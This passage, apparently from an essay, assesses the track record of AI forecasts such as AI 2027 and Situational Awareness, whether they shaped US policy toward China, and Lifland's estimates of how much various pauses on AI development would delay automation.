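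Other forecasts show the same weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" as "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The essay predicted American chip controls but got the timing wrong, and it exaggerated the effect of AI propaganda. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions, rating three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

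His prediction that open models would fade was wrong, and this weakens his argument for guarding American secrets. If anyone can download a model a few months behind the best, securing the best one preserves a lead of only a few months. It is still unclear whether his boldest political prediction, a government-run AGI project, will come true.

Three works are a small sample, and the grading favours technical forecasts because they can earn partial credit. A test score can be 75% of the way to its target, but a government has either merged its AI companies or it hasn't. Some political claims also came true early, such as the Pentagon contracts. Still, it makes sense that technical forecasts would hold up better than political ones. AI progress depends on the work of thousands of engineers and billions of dollars of equipment, so it tends to follow a trend, while a single leader can quickly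 reverse a policy, as President Trump did with the H20.

Research on political forecasting supports this caution. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. Specialists did little better than well-informed outsiders and worse than simple statistical rules. Scenario exercises did not help. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine possible futures in increasing detail, their probabilities added up to well over 100%, consistent with the conjunction fallacy.

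Role play has a better record. Kesten Green reported in 2002 that people who acted out six real conflicts correctly predicted the parties' decisions 64% of the time. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, and people who only thought about the conflicts 28%. This counts in favour of *AI 2027*, whose writers ran about 25 tabletop exercises. However, Green's players chose from a short list of possible decisions in familiar kinds of dispute, whereas nobody has faced a crisis over superintelligence.

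Skill at forecasting politics may not carry over to forecasting AI, or the reverse. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections and wars but did worst on AI. It would be equally risky to trust the forecasts Kokotajlo's team made about Beijing because it was right about revenue.

The same gap appears in forecasts about society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue, in contrast to *AI 2027*, that AI will spread gradually because people and institutions take a long time to change. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. So far the evidence favors Kokotajlo's team on what AI can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how quickly it changes everything else. The two views will diverge more sharply if AI takes over AI research in 2027, since that requires little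 cooperation from the rest of society.

### Do forecasts change policy?

Some officials have read this work. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) says that *Situational Awareness* was widely read in policy circles. In May 2025 Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, whether the government might have to pause AI. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

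His answer shows how a warning about racing can become an argument for it. Kokotajlo's team wrote a story in which refusing to pause kills almost everyone, but a powerful reader came away worried about what would happen if only one side paused. He may have held that view before he read it, since competition with China had been a standard argument in Washington for years.

Another forecast may have influenced the policy it predicted. In a June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, and that November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund one. But the commission's job is to assess risks from China, and people already often compared AI development to the Manhattan Project, so it might have made the recommendation anyway. Without drafts or emails that mention the essay, the timing shows only that influence was possible.

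A forecast could bring about the race it describes only if officials believed it and acted on it, and the rival noticed and responded. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment gives some support for the last step, since players took more risks after their opponent had done so. There is little evidence for the earlier steps. The administration in which Vance serves later licensed the sale of H200 chips to China, which no government convinced by *AI 2027*'s account of Beijing would have done. Several of Trump's advisers also rejected the idea that AGI was near. The forecasts have probably given people new words for a fear they already had more often than they have created that fear.

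Forecasters also try to influence policy directly, by estimating what a measure would achieve. The day after Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published estimates of its effect:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
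|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, as Amodei proposes for the whole industry | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay itself postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. It has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. A waiting period works better because it applies to every new model, each time interrupting the loop in which one model helps build the next. The figures depend on companies keeping the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has so far adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

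These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from the group whose model had just failed to predict METR's result. The ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than the numbers of days, because it follows from how each measure works. Lifland himself thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low.

His advice about China depends on a different judgement, that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an American slowdown is not enough without an agreement between the two countries. He wants an early American pause partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious.

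### Judging the next scenario

New scenarios appear every few months, and a reader can learn a lot about each one by asking a few questions. The table applies those questions to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same group's proposal for an American-Chinese slowdown.

| Question | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|
| Is it a forecast or a recommendation? | A recommendation, with a forecast of what happens if governments ignore it |
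| What has to go right, and how likely is all of it together? | Both countries agree, declare their computing power, keep to a pause and make companies publish their algorithms |
| What is the evidence for the political steps? | An incident channel, regular talks and vague promises of guardrails |
| What could prove it wrong soon? | The no-deal forecast, if AI research is still far from automated at the end of 2027 |
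| How have its writers done before? | Well on technology, poorly on China |
| Is the advice still good if the story is wrong? | Partly, because some steps are useful without a full deal |

If each of the four steps had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole deal would have a chance of about 6%. Odds that low would discredit a forecast that the deal will happen, but they don't rule out recommending it, because governments can change the odds by trying and an unlikely deal may be worth pursuing if the alternative is bad enough. They do mean that the plan needs a fallback. Lifland describes one in which the United States, if talks fail and China seems determined to race, resumes development as slowly as it can without losing the race.

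The plan's dates already look outdated. When the group published it in July, it expected superintelligence in 2030 without a deal. In November its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028. Axios reported the group's view that people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. If the newer forecast is right, Washington and Beijing have perhaps a year to negotiate an inspection system more intrusive than any they have accepted for nuclear weapons. Even if it is wrong and they have longer, registering large data centres or agreeing how to count chips would make a later deal easier.
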